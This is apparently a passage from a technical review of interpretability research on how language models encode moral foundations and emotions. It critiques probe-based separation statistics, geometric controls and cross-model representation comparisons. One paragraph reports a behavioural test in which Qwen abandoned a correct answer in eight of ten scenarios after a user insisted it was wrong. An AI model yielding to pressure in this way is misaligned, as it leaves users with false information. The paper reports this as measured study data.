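Here A and B are the scores of the labelled posts and the baseline posts, and σ is the typical spread within a group. W₁ is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If the two distributions have the same shape, the result is the difference between their averages in standard deviations.

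In the seven base models, the distances for all 35 combinations of model and foundation were between 0.16 and 0.71. If the scores of labelled and baseline posts are normally distributed with equal spread, a distance of d corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUC is the chance that a random labelled post outscores a random baseline post. Under the same assumption, the best accuracy a single cut-off could reach on an even mixture of the two groups is Φ(d/2).

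| Case | Distance | Labelled post scores higher (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest combination | 0.16 | 55 | 53 |
| Loyalty, median of base models | 0.24 | 57 | 55 |
| Authority, median of base models | 0.39 | 61 | 58 |
| Sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest | 0.71 | 69 | 64 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both of the last two columns. At the lower end, the direction gives almost no information about an individual post, and even at the upper end the two groups overlap heavily. Yu and colleagues report AUCs close to these converted values, with medians of 0.56 for loyalty and 0.61 for authority.

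Yu and colleagues also chose layers in a way that makes the results look stronger. The distance can never be negative, so they first discarded every layer where the labelled posts scored lower than the baseline, then took the largest distance among the rest. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled posts scored lower in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. This reversal was also common in the middle layers of the larger Qwen2.5 models, but never occurred in Qwen2.5-7B. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a useless direction would usually produce some positive distance. Two other measures gave the same ranking of models and foundations, but they were applied to the layers already chosen. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search would show how much of the separation comes from the selection.

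Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral encoding as "isomorphic to human judgment", but these results support a much weaker claim. The labels record which moral concern people saw in a post, not whether they thought anyone had done wrong. Two readers can agree that a post is about care and still disagree about who is to blame. The results may also reflect vocabulary, since posts about care tend to contain words like "hurt" and "protect". Word counts from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a published list used elsewhere in the study, would be a natural baseline for testing this.

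The test is demanding because the directions come from single sentences about misconduct, mostly written by a model, while the posts are people's own, more varied writing. Some accuracy is inevitably lost between such different kinds of text, so the weak separation may understate what the models represent. Training a probe on some of the posts and testing it on others would show how much information about the labels the activations contain.

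The SAE features closest to the moral directions suggest that the directions partly capture topics. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, some features near the care direction respond to descriptions of atrocities and suffering, as expected, but another responds to advice on preventing disease, including a text on keeping children free of cavities. A feature near the authority direction responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one near the fairness direction responds to the quality of medical evidence. GPT-5.1 assigned these features to the foundations and human experts checked the assignments, so automatic labelling errors alone don't explain the loose fit.

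### One moral direction or several

The Reddit test treats each foundation separately, so it cannot show whether a model has several moral concepts or one general detector of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in three base models: OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, OLMo-2 with 7 billion, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion but uses only about 1.3 billion for each token. Cosines near 1 between the six moral directions would mean that they are one shared direction, cosines near 0 would mean that they are unrelated, and values in between would mean that they are distinct but related.

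In the smallest model, the mean cosine between pairs of moral directions was 0.23 to 0.27 in the layers where the directions were stable, which rules out a single moral detector. This partial similarity doesn't yet show that the directions are related by moral content, because every probe compares striking sentences with bland ones, and that shared contrast could itself make the directions similar.

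Reblitz-Richardson therefore built six non-moral probes in the same way as the moral ones, pairing each text with its own matched neutral counterpart. The probes covered sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. A second control used the same 40 neutral statements for all six concepts instead of matched counterparts.

| Six directions | Neutral texts | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
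| Random | none | about 0 |
| Non-moral concepts | matched to each text | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations | matched to each text | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts | same 40 for all | 0.53 |

Simple geometry explains the last row. Suppose that the average activations for two concepts, a and b, and for the neutral text, n, are at right angles to one another and all have length 1. The directions are then a − n and b − n. Their dot product is 1, because both contain −n, and each has length √2, so their cosine is

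$$\frac{(a-n)\cdot(b-n)}{\lVert a-n\rVert\,\lVert b-n\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2} = 0.5$$

Two unrelated concepts look strongly related only because they share a contrast text. Matched neutral texts remove this effect. With them, the non-moral directions have a cosine of 0.013, while the moral directions still have a cosine of 0.26. All six non-moral probes classified their texts perfectly at their best layer, so faulty probes do not explain their low cosine.

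The control is limited, though, because tense, register and grammaticality have little to do with one another, whereas the six foundations all belong to one domain. Six kinds of illness or six branches of law might also share a component. The result shows that the foundations are related in the model, but showing that this relation is unusual requires comparing them with another set of closely related concepts.

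Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the analysis on 30 of the original vignettes, five per foundation, and again found positive cosines, with means of 0.42 to 0.62 across the layers of the 7B model. But this analysis compared all the foundations with one shared set of neutral texts, a method that also produced a cosine of 0.53 for unrelated concepts. It therefore adds little support for a specifically moral component.

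### What a dilemma shares with its parts

If a model represents care and authority separately, a conflict between them might combine the two. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral texts, which gave a dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of this direction lies in the plane spanned by the two foundation directions:

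$$S = \lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(w_A,\,w_B)}\; w_{\text{dilemma}} \rVert^2$$

All three w's have length 1, so S is 1 if the dilemma direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The average was 0.118, so about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction comes from its two component foundations. Planes spanned by two foundations that were not part of the dilemma scored 0.044. This is a better baseline than a random direction, which would score 0.001, because all moral directions have something in common.

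The 12 per cent figure uses the best layer for each pair of foundations. Averaged over all layers, the figure is 9.1 per cent for the right foundations and 3.9 per cent for the wrong ones, and it is higher for the right ones at every layer. The other two models show nearly the same ratio. Directions are also more similar between dilemmas that share a foundation (cosine 0.27) than between those that do not (0.20). The model's representation of a dilemma therefore reflects, to a small extent, which moral concerns are in conflict.

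Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88 per cent represents the conflict itself, such as tension and trade-offs. But style is at least as likely to explain much of the difference, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility elsewhere in the paper. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs of texts, which makes its direction noisy.

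Directions for the same foundation can differ greatly when they are built from different texts. In the 7B model, the directions built from the vignettes had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with those built from the original sentences. Squaring these figures gives a shared part of about 4 per cent at most, compared with 9 per cent for dilemmas in that model. Noise probably explains much of the low overlap, since there were only five vignettes per foundation. Still, if directions from two sets of texts about care alone can share so little, a large unshared part for dilemmas is not evidence that the model represents moral conflict.

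The two foundations contribute about equally to the part that lies in the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the two claims as conflicting and has not resolved the conflict. But the probe was trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral texts, so if the model had already resolved the conflict, the probe could miss a verdict represented along another direction.

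### Whether the foundations form the predicted groups

If models followed Moral Foundations Theory, directions within the individualizing group (care, fairness and liberty) or within the binding group (loyalty, authority and sanctity) would have higher cosines than directions from different groups. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines at layer 7 of the 1B model show no such pattern:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
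|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average is 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them. Reblitz-Richardson tested this difference by comparing it with the difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The difference for the predicted division was not unusual at any layer, and the lowest p-value was 0.40.

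That test could not have reached significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, whatever the data. There are only ten distinct ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson points this out and claims only to have found no evidence for the groups.

The size of the difference is more informative than the p-value. It ranged from −0.014 to 0.007 across the 16 layers, while individual cosines at layer 7 alone ranged from 0.19 to 0.33. If these models grouped the foundations strongly in the way the theory predicts, the difference should have been much larger. A weak tendency to group them that way remains possible, and a test that resampled the sentences within each foundation, instead of permuting six labels, could bound its size.

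Yu and colleagues approached the question through the Reddit posts, by measuring how well directions that contrast two foundations separate the posts labelled with each. Their main text presents the results as support for a pluralist theory of morality, but an appendix reports that the theory's two groups do not appear:

- Loyalty and authority are almost indistinguishable in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27.
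- Fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14.
- Sanctity is far from most other foundations in 12 of the 14. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its distance from authority is 0.82.

They summarise this as three clusters: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness with loyalty and authority. Loyalty and authority nearly merge, which also weakens the claim that the models separate all five foundations. At a distance of 0.06, the direction ranks a pair of posts correctly only 52 per cent of the time.

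Reblitz-Richardson's table fits this account better than the paper's summary suggests. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine of any pair, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the rest. The same is true at layer 15. Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises that a clustering algorithm groups care with sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protection. But the cosine between care and sanctity is below average at all three layers for which the paper prints cosines, so the algorithm may be grouping them only because both are outliers.

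Two studies with different models, texts and measures found a similar arrangement, which differs from the one in the theory. Yu and colleagues suggest that training encourages models to associate fairness, loyalty and authority with compliance. Training as an assistant cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models show the pattern too. The pattern may also come from the way people write, since complaints about unfair treatment are often about bosses, courts or governments.

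These results do not refute the theory as an account of people. Yu and colleagues note that surveys in different countries do not always find the two groups either, and in some samples fairness is not closely tied to care. The results also do not show that the foundations are natural categories for a model. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the 7B model's activations on moral sentences without using the labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe trained on labels can find the foundations, but they are not the main way the model's activations differ between moral sentences.

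### Ratings of actions and activity in the brain

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, using people's judgments of particular actions. They took 251,334 judgments from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection about everyday behaviour. Each judgment covers which moral foundation an action falls under, how good or bad it is, and how many people would probably agree. They split each foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, and combined the ratings of goodness and agreement into a measure of how typical the action is of that virtue or vice. They then recorded the activations of 23 open-weight models on 16,135 of the actions.

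The match was weak by every measure. If a model represents the most typical cases as the centre of a category, actions closer to that centre should be more typical. The correlation between closeness and typicality averaged 0.37 at the best layer and never exceeded 0.55. Linear probes explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the human scores, for care and harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best average over the ten categories was 26 per cent.

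People's inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall. Li and colleagues kept only actions that a single person had judged, and nobody can predict one person's rating perfectly. Without a second rating of the same actions, we can't tell how close to 100 per cent a perfect model could come. The 34 per cent figure indicates a poor match with these ratings, but the match with what people think on average may be better.

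Li and colleagues also found that the centres of care and harm had a positive cosine in 18 of 23 models, as did those of authority and its opposite, subversion, in 21 of 23. Sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in every model. Li and colleagues conclude that most models fail to separate care from harm, but a model can distinguish two categories even if their centres have a positive cosine. For example, if care lies at (1, 0.5) and harm at (1, −0.5), their cosine is 0.6, but the second number tells them apart. The first number could represent what helping and hurting have in common, such as someone's suffering, and the second whether the action is good or bad.

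In the other studies too, a single direction for "care" can show that a text concerns suffering without showing whether the model represents the action as right. The models that Li and colleagues tested often seem to represent the subject matter more strongly than the moral judgement.

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), unlike Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson, describe models' moral geometry as consistent with Moral Foundations Theory. Their paper, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, compares several mid-sized models with human ratings and brain scans. They could decode the theory's foundations best from the middle layers, and the same layers predicted how wrong people judged an action to be. The closest match in the brain was with the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline towards the back of the head.

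Predicting wrongness ratings better than chance is compatible with the modest figures of Li and colleagues, so these results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The brain result is also hard to interpret. In an experiment that UC Santa Barbara described in 2023, 64 people judged moral violations and breaches of social norms while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The posterior cingulate was among the regions that responded differently to moral violations than to breaches of social norms, whichever moral foundation the violations concerned. A resemblance between this region and a model may therefore partly reflect a broad difference between moral and other judgments. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) compared older models such as BERT with scans of people making moral judgments, and found that larger models also tend to match brain activity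 better.

### Moral content or emotional charge

Descriptions of cruelty and betrayal are upsetting as well as immoral. The component that the six moral directions share could therefore represent emotional charge, and Reblitz-Richardson calls this the main unresolved objection. Sentiment is only one of the six concepts in the non-moral battery, and the low average doesn't show how close the sentiment direction is to the moral ones. Measuring the cosine between them would be a simple first check. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a fuller control that uses emotional but non-moral sentences, for example about illness or good luck, with matched neutral counterparts.

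Yu and colleagues checked their vignettes with VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words. Loyalty scenarios scored 0.21 on average, authority scenarios −0.19 and social-norm scenarios 0.01. Because loyalty scored above the social-norm scenarios and authority below them, a shared negative tone can't explain all the contrasts. But a word list is a crude way to measure the tone of these vignettes. VADER rates the loyalty scenarios as the most positive even though they describe disloyal acts, presumably because words like "friend" and "team" are positive.

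The authority and social-norm scenarios differ in sentiment by about one standard deviation, which is larger than any separation found on Reddit. If posts about moral issues use more negative words than the baseline posts, this difference in wording makes it easier for a direction built from negative scenarios to separate them, and harder for one built from positive scenarios. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. Matching the scenarios for sentiment would show whether this is a coincidence.

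Emotional wording affects models' moral judgments. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "feeling joy" to descriptions of disputed behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. In Qwen3-8B, positive emotions raised the acceptability rating by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The added emotion reversed which of two claims a model judged more reasonable in up to 20 per cent of comparisons. People who judged the same kind of material showed no such systematic shift.

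This makes the objection more plausible, but only for some models, since the shifts were much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash than in Qwen3-8B. Remorse raised the ratings and relief lowered them, so the models don't simply treat pleasant as good. Saim and Jiang measured answers rather than activations, so the emotional phrase may change how a model turns its moral representation into an answer without changing the representation itself.

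Evidence from inside models points to a related possibility, that the shared component represents evaluation in general. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ in morality and others in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of reasoning. Five people who did not know the intended categories confirmed the classification of 227 pairs. The researchers then copied the output of individual attention heads from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how much this changed the model's verdict.

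In all 14 models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the ten heads identified as moral mattered just as much for the other standards. When the prompt included the word "morally", the heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral and other judgments. Without the word, the moral share was about 10 per cent smaller. The heads also had the same share, without "morally", for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is judged. With "morally", their share for these phrases was halfway between their shares for non-moral judgments of conduct and for phrases about things. The heads also matter for ordinary moral judgments. On scenarios from ETHICS, a standard test set, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads.

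The models nevertheless represent which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But removing the direction that carries this information, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the moral verdict by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. So a model can distinguish a moral wrong from bad manners and still judge both in much the same way.

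These experiments trace what produces a verdict, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral text from neutral text. The heads and the shared component may therefore be unrelated. A joint test would train probes on emotional events without wrongdoing, such as a death from illness, and on calm descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a false entry in a company's accounts. If the shared component represents morality, it should respond to the false entry but not to the death.

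## Comparing the same concept across models

The emotion and morality studies mostly analysed each model separately and then compared summary statistics, such as the correlation with human ratings of valence. Two models can have the same summary statistic and still arrange individual emotions differently. A stricter test is to use an emotion's vector in one model to predict its vector in another.

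### Predicting one model's emotion vectors from another's

In October 2026, Hollowell compared emotion vectors across six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell gave all six the same stories, written by Claude, about 171 emotions. For each pair of models, Hollowell predicted each emotion's vector once, using a Procrustes map fitted without that emotion. A prediction was correct if it was closer to the right emotion's vector than to any other, and a random guess would be correct once in 171 attempts on average.

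Across the fifteen pairs, 2,564 of 2,565 predictions succeeded, and the one failure came from the map between the tuned 2B model and the 9B base model. Hollowell had chosen in advance the map from the smallest base model to the largest as the main test. Every prediction from that map succeeded, and the predicted vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.972 with the real ones. Hollowell also shuffled the emotions in the second model and refitted this map 10,000 times, and no shuffled version scored as high.

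A few broad directions carry most of the information the maps rely on. The median prediction stayed correct until Hollowell cut the first model's vectors to fewer than ten principal components.

However, these six models are closely related. Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, so they learned to imitate the predictions of a larger model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the same agreement between models from different developers.

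The models also differ in ways the maps cannot show. The first principal component accounts for about 32 per cent of the variation between emotions in the 2B models but only 27 per cent in the 27B models, so the 27B models spread the emotions over more directions. The 27B models also connect emotion vectors to words later in the network. Hollowell multiplied each vector by the matrix a model uses to score possible next tokens, then checked where the emotion's own word ranked among the 256,000 tokens. The median emotion word ranked in the top 10,000 from the first layer onward in the 2B and 9B models, but in the 27B models it stayed outside the top 10,000 until layer 23, halfway through the network, when it entered abruptly.

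### How much of the match comes from vocabulary

The words in the shared stories could account for much of the match, so Hollowell built the first model's vectors from stories on half of the 100 topics and the second model's from stories on the other half. The maps still ranked the right emotion first or second in the median case. But Hollowell also matched emotions between the two halves using only word counts, without a language model, and about 88 per cent of the matches were correct in either direction. Leaving out the names of the emotions made no difference.

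Another control used the models' embedding tables and none of their layers. Hollowell averaged each table's token vectors over the stories and refitted the maps. Every emotion's predicted vector was closest to that emotion's actual vector, for all six models and in both directions. The predictions were only slightly less exact than those for vectors from two thirds of the way through the models, with median cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 compared with 0.97 to 0.98.

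Even this perfect score may not require the tables to agree about meaning. Before any clean-up, an emotion vector from an embedding table is

$$v_e = E^\top (c_e - \bar c)$$

where E is the table, with one row per token, c with subscript e lists how often each token occurs in the stories for emotion e, and c̄ is the average of these lists over all emotions. The lists are the same for every Gemma 2 model, because the models share a vocabulary and read the same stories. If E contained only random numbers, multiplying by it would still roughly preserve the angles between the lists. The typical error in a cosine would be about 1/√2304, or 0.02, for the narrowest model. Two untrained tables could therefore arrange the emotions in much the same way. Repeating the test with random tables would show how much of the score depends on training.

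Emotion vectors respond when a Tylenol dose in a text becomes dangerous, even if only the number changes, so vocabulary cannot explain everything they do. Texts that differ this little would better test whether models agree. Researchers could check whether the same small change in wording moves two models' activations towards the same emotion.

### Small models from different developers

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared models with more varied origins. The main comparison covers Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B from Hugging Face, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong counts these as five families, although Meta made both Llama models.

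Jeong gave every model the same short passages, which describe people feeling one of 20 emotions or nothing in particular. Jeong recorded the activation at the last token, averaged it over the passages for each category and subtracted the mean across categories, giving 21 vectors. For each model, Jeong used the layer where these vectors were most distinct from one another. This choice used no data from other models, so it does not favour agreement between them.

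Jeong then used rank correlation to compare the models' tables of similarities between emotions, each with 210 distinct entries. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the correlations ranged from 0.74 for Qwen and Llama 3.1 to 0.92 for the two Llama models, and averaged 0.83. One of the Llama models has 2.7 times as many parameters as the other, so a shared developer seems to matter more than size, at least in this one case.

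Models with similar emotion tables can behave very differently. In one of Jeong's behavioural tests, a user insisted over five turns that a correct answer was wrong. Qwen gave up its answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 in two of ten, yet their emotion tables correlated at 0.81. This is only one pair of models, and there is no obvious reason why the arrangement of emotions should determine how a model responds when a user disputes a fact.

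Agreement between models from different developers is harder to dismiss than agreement within the Gemma 2 family, because these models have different tokenizers, designs and training data. But all the models were given the same passages, so their agreement could partly reflect the words in those passages. Jeong's use of the last token reduces this risk somewhat, since that token is often just a full stop and any information about emotion has to reach it through attention. Attention could still carry a rough summary of the vocabulary. Correlating each model's table with one computed from word counts would show how much of the 0.83 agreement goes beyond shared vocabulary.

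### Describing a direction by its similarity to 300 prompts

Jeong's tables describe each emotion only by its similarity to other emotions. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use a wider frame of reference. They describe a direction by its similarity to 300 fixed prompts, which they call anchors. The anchors come from 15 standard test sets and include exam questions, film reviews and harmful requests. For each model, the method has three steps:

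1. Record the activation at the last token of every anchor, and subtract the average over all 300.
2. Compute a concept direction as a difference of means, for example between 100 angry messages and 100 joyful ones.
3. Compute the cosine between the direction and each anchor.

The result is a list of 300 numbers,

$$u_i = \frac{(a_i - \bar a)\cdot v}{\lVert a_i - \bar a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 300$$

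where a with subscript i is the activation for anchor i, ā is the average over the anchors and v is the concept direction. Rotating a model's whole activation space turns the anchors and the direction together, so it leaves the list unchanged. The lists also have the same length for every model, whatever its width. Kim and Han can therefore measure agreement between two models by the cosine between their lists.

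They applied this to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, using ten contrasts. The table shows average agreement for some of the contrasts.

| Contrast | Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Between Gemma and the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and joy | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 |
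| Toxic comments and news articles | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Maths problems and other questions | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Factual and opinion questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| All ten | 0.79 | 0.19 |

In some of these contrasts, the two sides differ in more than the named concept. Toxic comments differ from news articles in length, style and subject, so the models may be agreeing about what a news article looks like rather than about toxicity. The emotion and sentiment figures are more informative because both sides of each contrast come from the same collection.

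The scores are probably somewhat too high. Kim and Han chose each model's layer from seven depths to maximise agreement between families, which gave them 16,807 possible combinations across the five models. This may not have raised the scores much, since agreement changed little across the middle layers. A more serious problem is that the 300 anchors are not 300 independent measurements. If their activations differ mainly along a few directions, such as harmful versus harmless, two concept directions can produce similar lists just because both point the same way along those few. The cosine between different concepts, such as anger in Llama and maths in Qwen, would be a useful baseline.

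Kim and Han also ran a more practical test of whether the lists can identify a concept in a new model without labelled examples from it. They trained a probe on four models and applied it to the fifth. For anger and joy, the probe ranked a random pair of messages correctly 76 to 78 per cent of the time in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 59 per cent of the time in Gemma. For sentiment, it was correct 82 to 92 per cent of the time in the first four models and 61 per cent in Gemma. So even among the four models that agree, a direction that looks nearly the same in each can be only moderately accurate on individual texts.

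Kim and Han also averaged the anger lists of the other four models, converted the result into a direction in Mistral's activation space, and used it to steer Mistral. A classifier scored the output as the probability of anger minus the probability of joy. The score rose by 0.53 between the strongest steering towards joy and the strongest steering towards anger. Mistral's own direction raised it by 1.17, while a random direction lowered it by 0.12. The converted direction therefore had nearly half the effect of Mistral's own, although Kim and Han used no emotional text from Mistral to build it.

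### Why Gemma differs from the others

Gemma did not appear unusual in the emotion studies. Its emotion vectors match human ratings about as well as Claude's do, although these correlations test only the order of emotions along one axis at a time. Hollowell's maps of Gemma 2 models of different sizes agree almost perfectly, but they can't reveal a peculiarity that all Gemma 2 models share. Neither comparison directly compares Gemma with Llama or Qwen.

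Gemma does look ordinary in one comparison between families: Choi and Weber's maps of emotions from Reddit comments, discussed earlier, were similar for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. However, Kim and Han found almost no agreement on sentiment and little on anger between models from the same two families. Choi and Weber compared emotions only with one another, while Kim and Han compared them with exam questions, film reviews and harmful requests. Gemma may therefore arrange the emotions in the usual way but place them differently relative to other kinds of text.

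Kim and Han do not explain the deviation, but it seems systematic from their figures. For each contrast, Gemma's agreement is nearly the same with each of the other four models. It is 0.62 or 0.63 for maths and between −0.11 and −0.14 for factual questions, whereas random errors would probably vary more. Kim and Han also trained a probe on the other four models to identify which of the ten contrasts a prompt came from. When they applied it to Gemma, it correctly classified 87 per cent of the harmful requests and 56 per cent of the science questions, but no more than 7 per cent of any other kind. This could happen if one or two very large directions dominate Gemma's activations, which would make its lists similar for every concept.

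Other studies found signs of such dominant directions in Gemma models. Jeong compared activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences. Their average cosine similarity was 0.997 in the base version of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.982 in the tuned version, compared with 0.49 to about 0.86 in the other model families. This model was also an outlier in Jeong's emotion comparison. The tuned version's table correlated at only 0.53 to 0.63 with those of the five main tuned models, and the base version's correlated at about 0.2 with every other table.

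*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares vectors for ordinary English words and also finds that the Gemma 3 models agree less with other families, scoring 0.66 to 0.71 against an average of 0.78. In Gemma 3 alone, a few coordinates of these vectors vary far more than the rest. Hollowell reports something similar for the embedding tables of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. There, the first principal component of the emotion vectors had almost no relation to valence until Hollowell removed the directions that dominate neutral text.

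Kim and Han subtract the average anchor activation but do not remove such directions. Repeating their comparison with Hollowell's clean-up would test this explanation directly. If Gemma's results then matched those of the other models, the deviation would mostly come from the measurement. Otherwise, Gemma would differ in a way that comparisons among emotions alone do not detect.

The number format may also have affected Jeong's result. Jeong ran the models in a 16-bit format with a limited range, and the Gemma 3 base model produced invalid values after about layer 12. Jeong took the emotion vectors from layer 9, before the invalid values appeared, but does not rule out that limited precision contributed to the extreme similarity there. The number format is unlikely to explain Kim and Han's result, because they used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range.

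### The general claim that models converge

The agreement among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, and the hypothesis treats text and images as two sets of shadows cast by the same world. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models represented captions more similarly to how vision models represented the matching pictures.

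Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison in 2026 with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. They first showed why wide models get similarity scores above zero even when nothing relates them. Many scores depend on the cross-covariance C, which records how each dimension of one model varies with each dimension of the other. For unrelated representations with independent, standardised dimensions, its expected squared size is

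$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x\, d_y}{n-1}$$

where the d's are the two models' widths and n is the number of items.

To correct for this and for the search over layers, they shuffle which caption goes with which picture and repeat the whole search many times. They then find the threshold τ that marks the top 5 per cent of all the best scores, including the real one, T. Finally, they rescale T so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

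$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.42. The large model has the higher score before calibration, but both score 0.14 after it.

Gröger and colleagues then measured how strongly the scores correlate with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two complete tables of similarities, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a Procrustes measure. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which claims only that models converge on which items are close to each other. They found no such agreement on how far apart neighbouring items are.

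This weakens the case for ever closer convergence between text and images, but it doesn't show that two language models don't resemble each other overall. It also matters for the studies of emotion, because Hollowell's largest models have 27 dimensions for every emotion, while the image–text comparison never had more than 8 per item. Hollowell's result should still hold up, because Hollowell tested it on emotions left out of the fit, fixed the layers in advance and used a shuffled baseline. Kim and Han's scores need calibration more, because Kim and Han chose layers based on how well those layers agreed.

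### Two replies from late 2026

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the calibrated comparison mixes two differences. Nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on exact similarities. To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and used the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that connects all n items with the smallest total length, and it always has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models have in common:

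$$S = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability. When You and colleagues also required shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, for both the tree and nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

However, the tree reflects global structure less than this suggests. If all distances differ, it contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. Two models that agreed only on nearest neighbours would therefore share many links. Counting only the remaining links would be a stronger test of global agreement.

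Murphy and Brostow present evidence of global agreement between language models, based on how activations affect the output rather than on the activations themselves. For each word t, they compute

$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

Here u is the vector the model uses to score the word as a possible output. The matrix J describes how a small change at a chosen layer alters the final layer, averaged over many texts. The result v is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, immediately or later. The comparison covers 1,456 common words in 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It uses a form of CKA corrected so that unrelated models score about 0.

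In late layers, the average score between model families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words. Language models therefore resemble each other strongly overall on this measure, even after the correction. But the score stopped rising at about 1 billion parameters, so it gives little support to the idea that models keep converging in this respect as they get larger. Agreement on nearest neighbours, however, continued to rise with size.

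Murphy and Brostow also found that two models are related mostly by a rotation. They fitted a Procrustes map on 6,000 words, used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words from one model to another, and steered the second model with them. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so they measured the effect on about 2,500 other words. In late layers, these effects correlated at 0.72 with the effects of the second model's own vectors. Using a map that could also stretch the space raised the correlation only to 0.78.

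A rotation is preferable because the model rescales each activation vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. Stretching the activation space in one direction would make this step shrink some vectors more than others, and no change to the next layer's weights could undo the distortion. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection or a uniform change of scale, avoids this problem. The angles within each model are therefore meaningful, but this gives no reason to expect two models to have the same angles.

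### Possible reasons for the agreement

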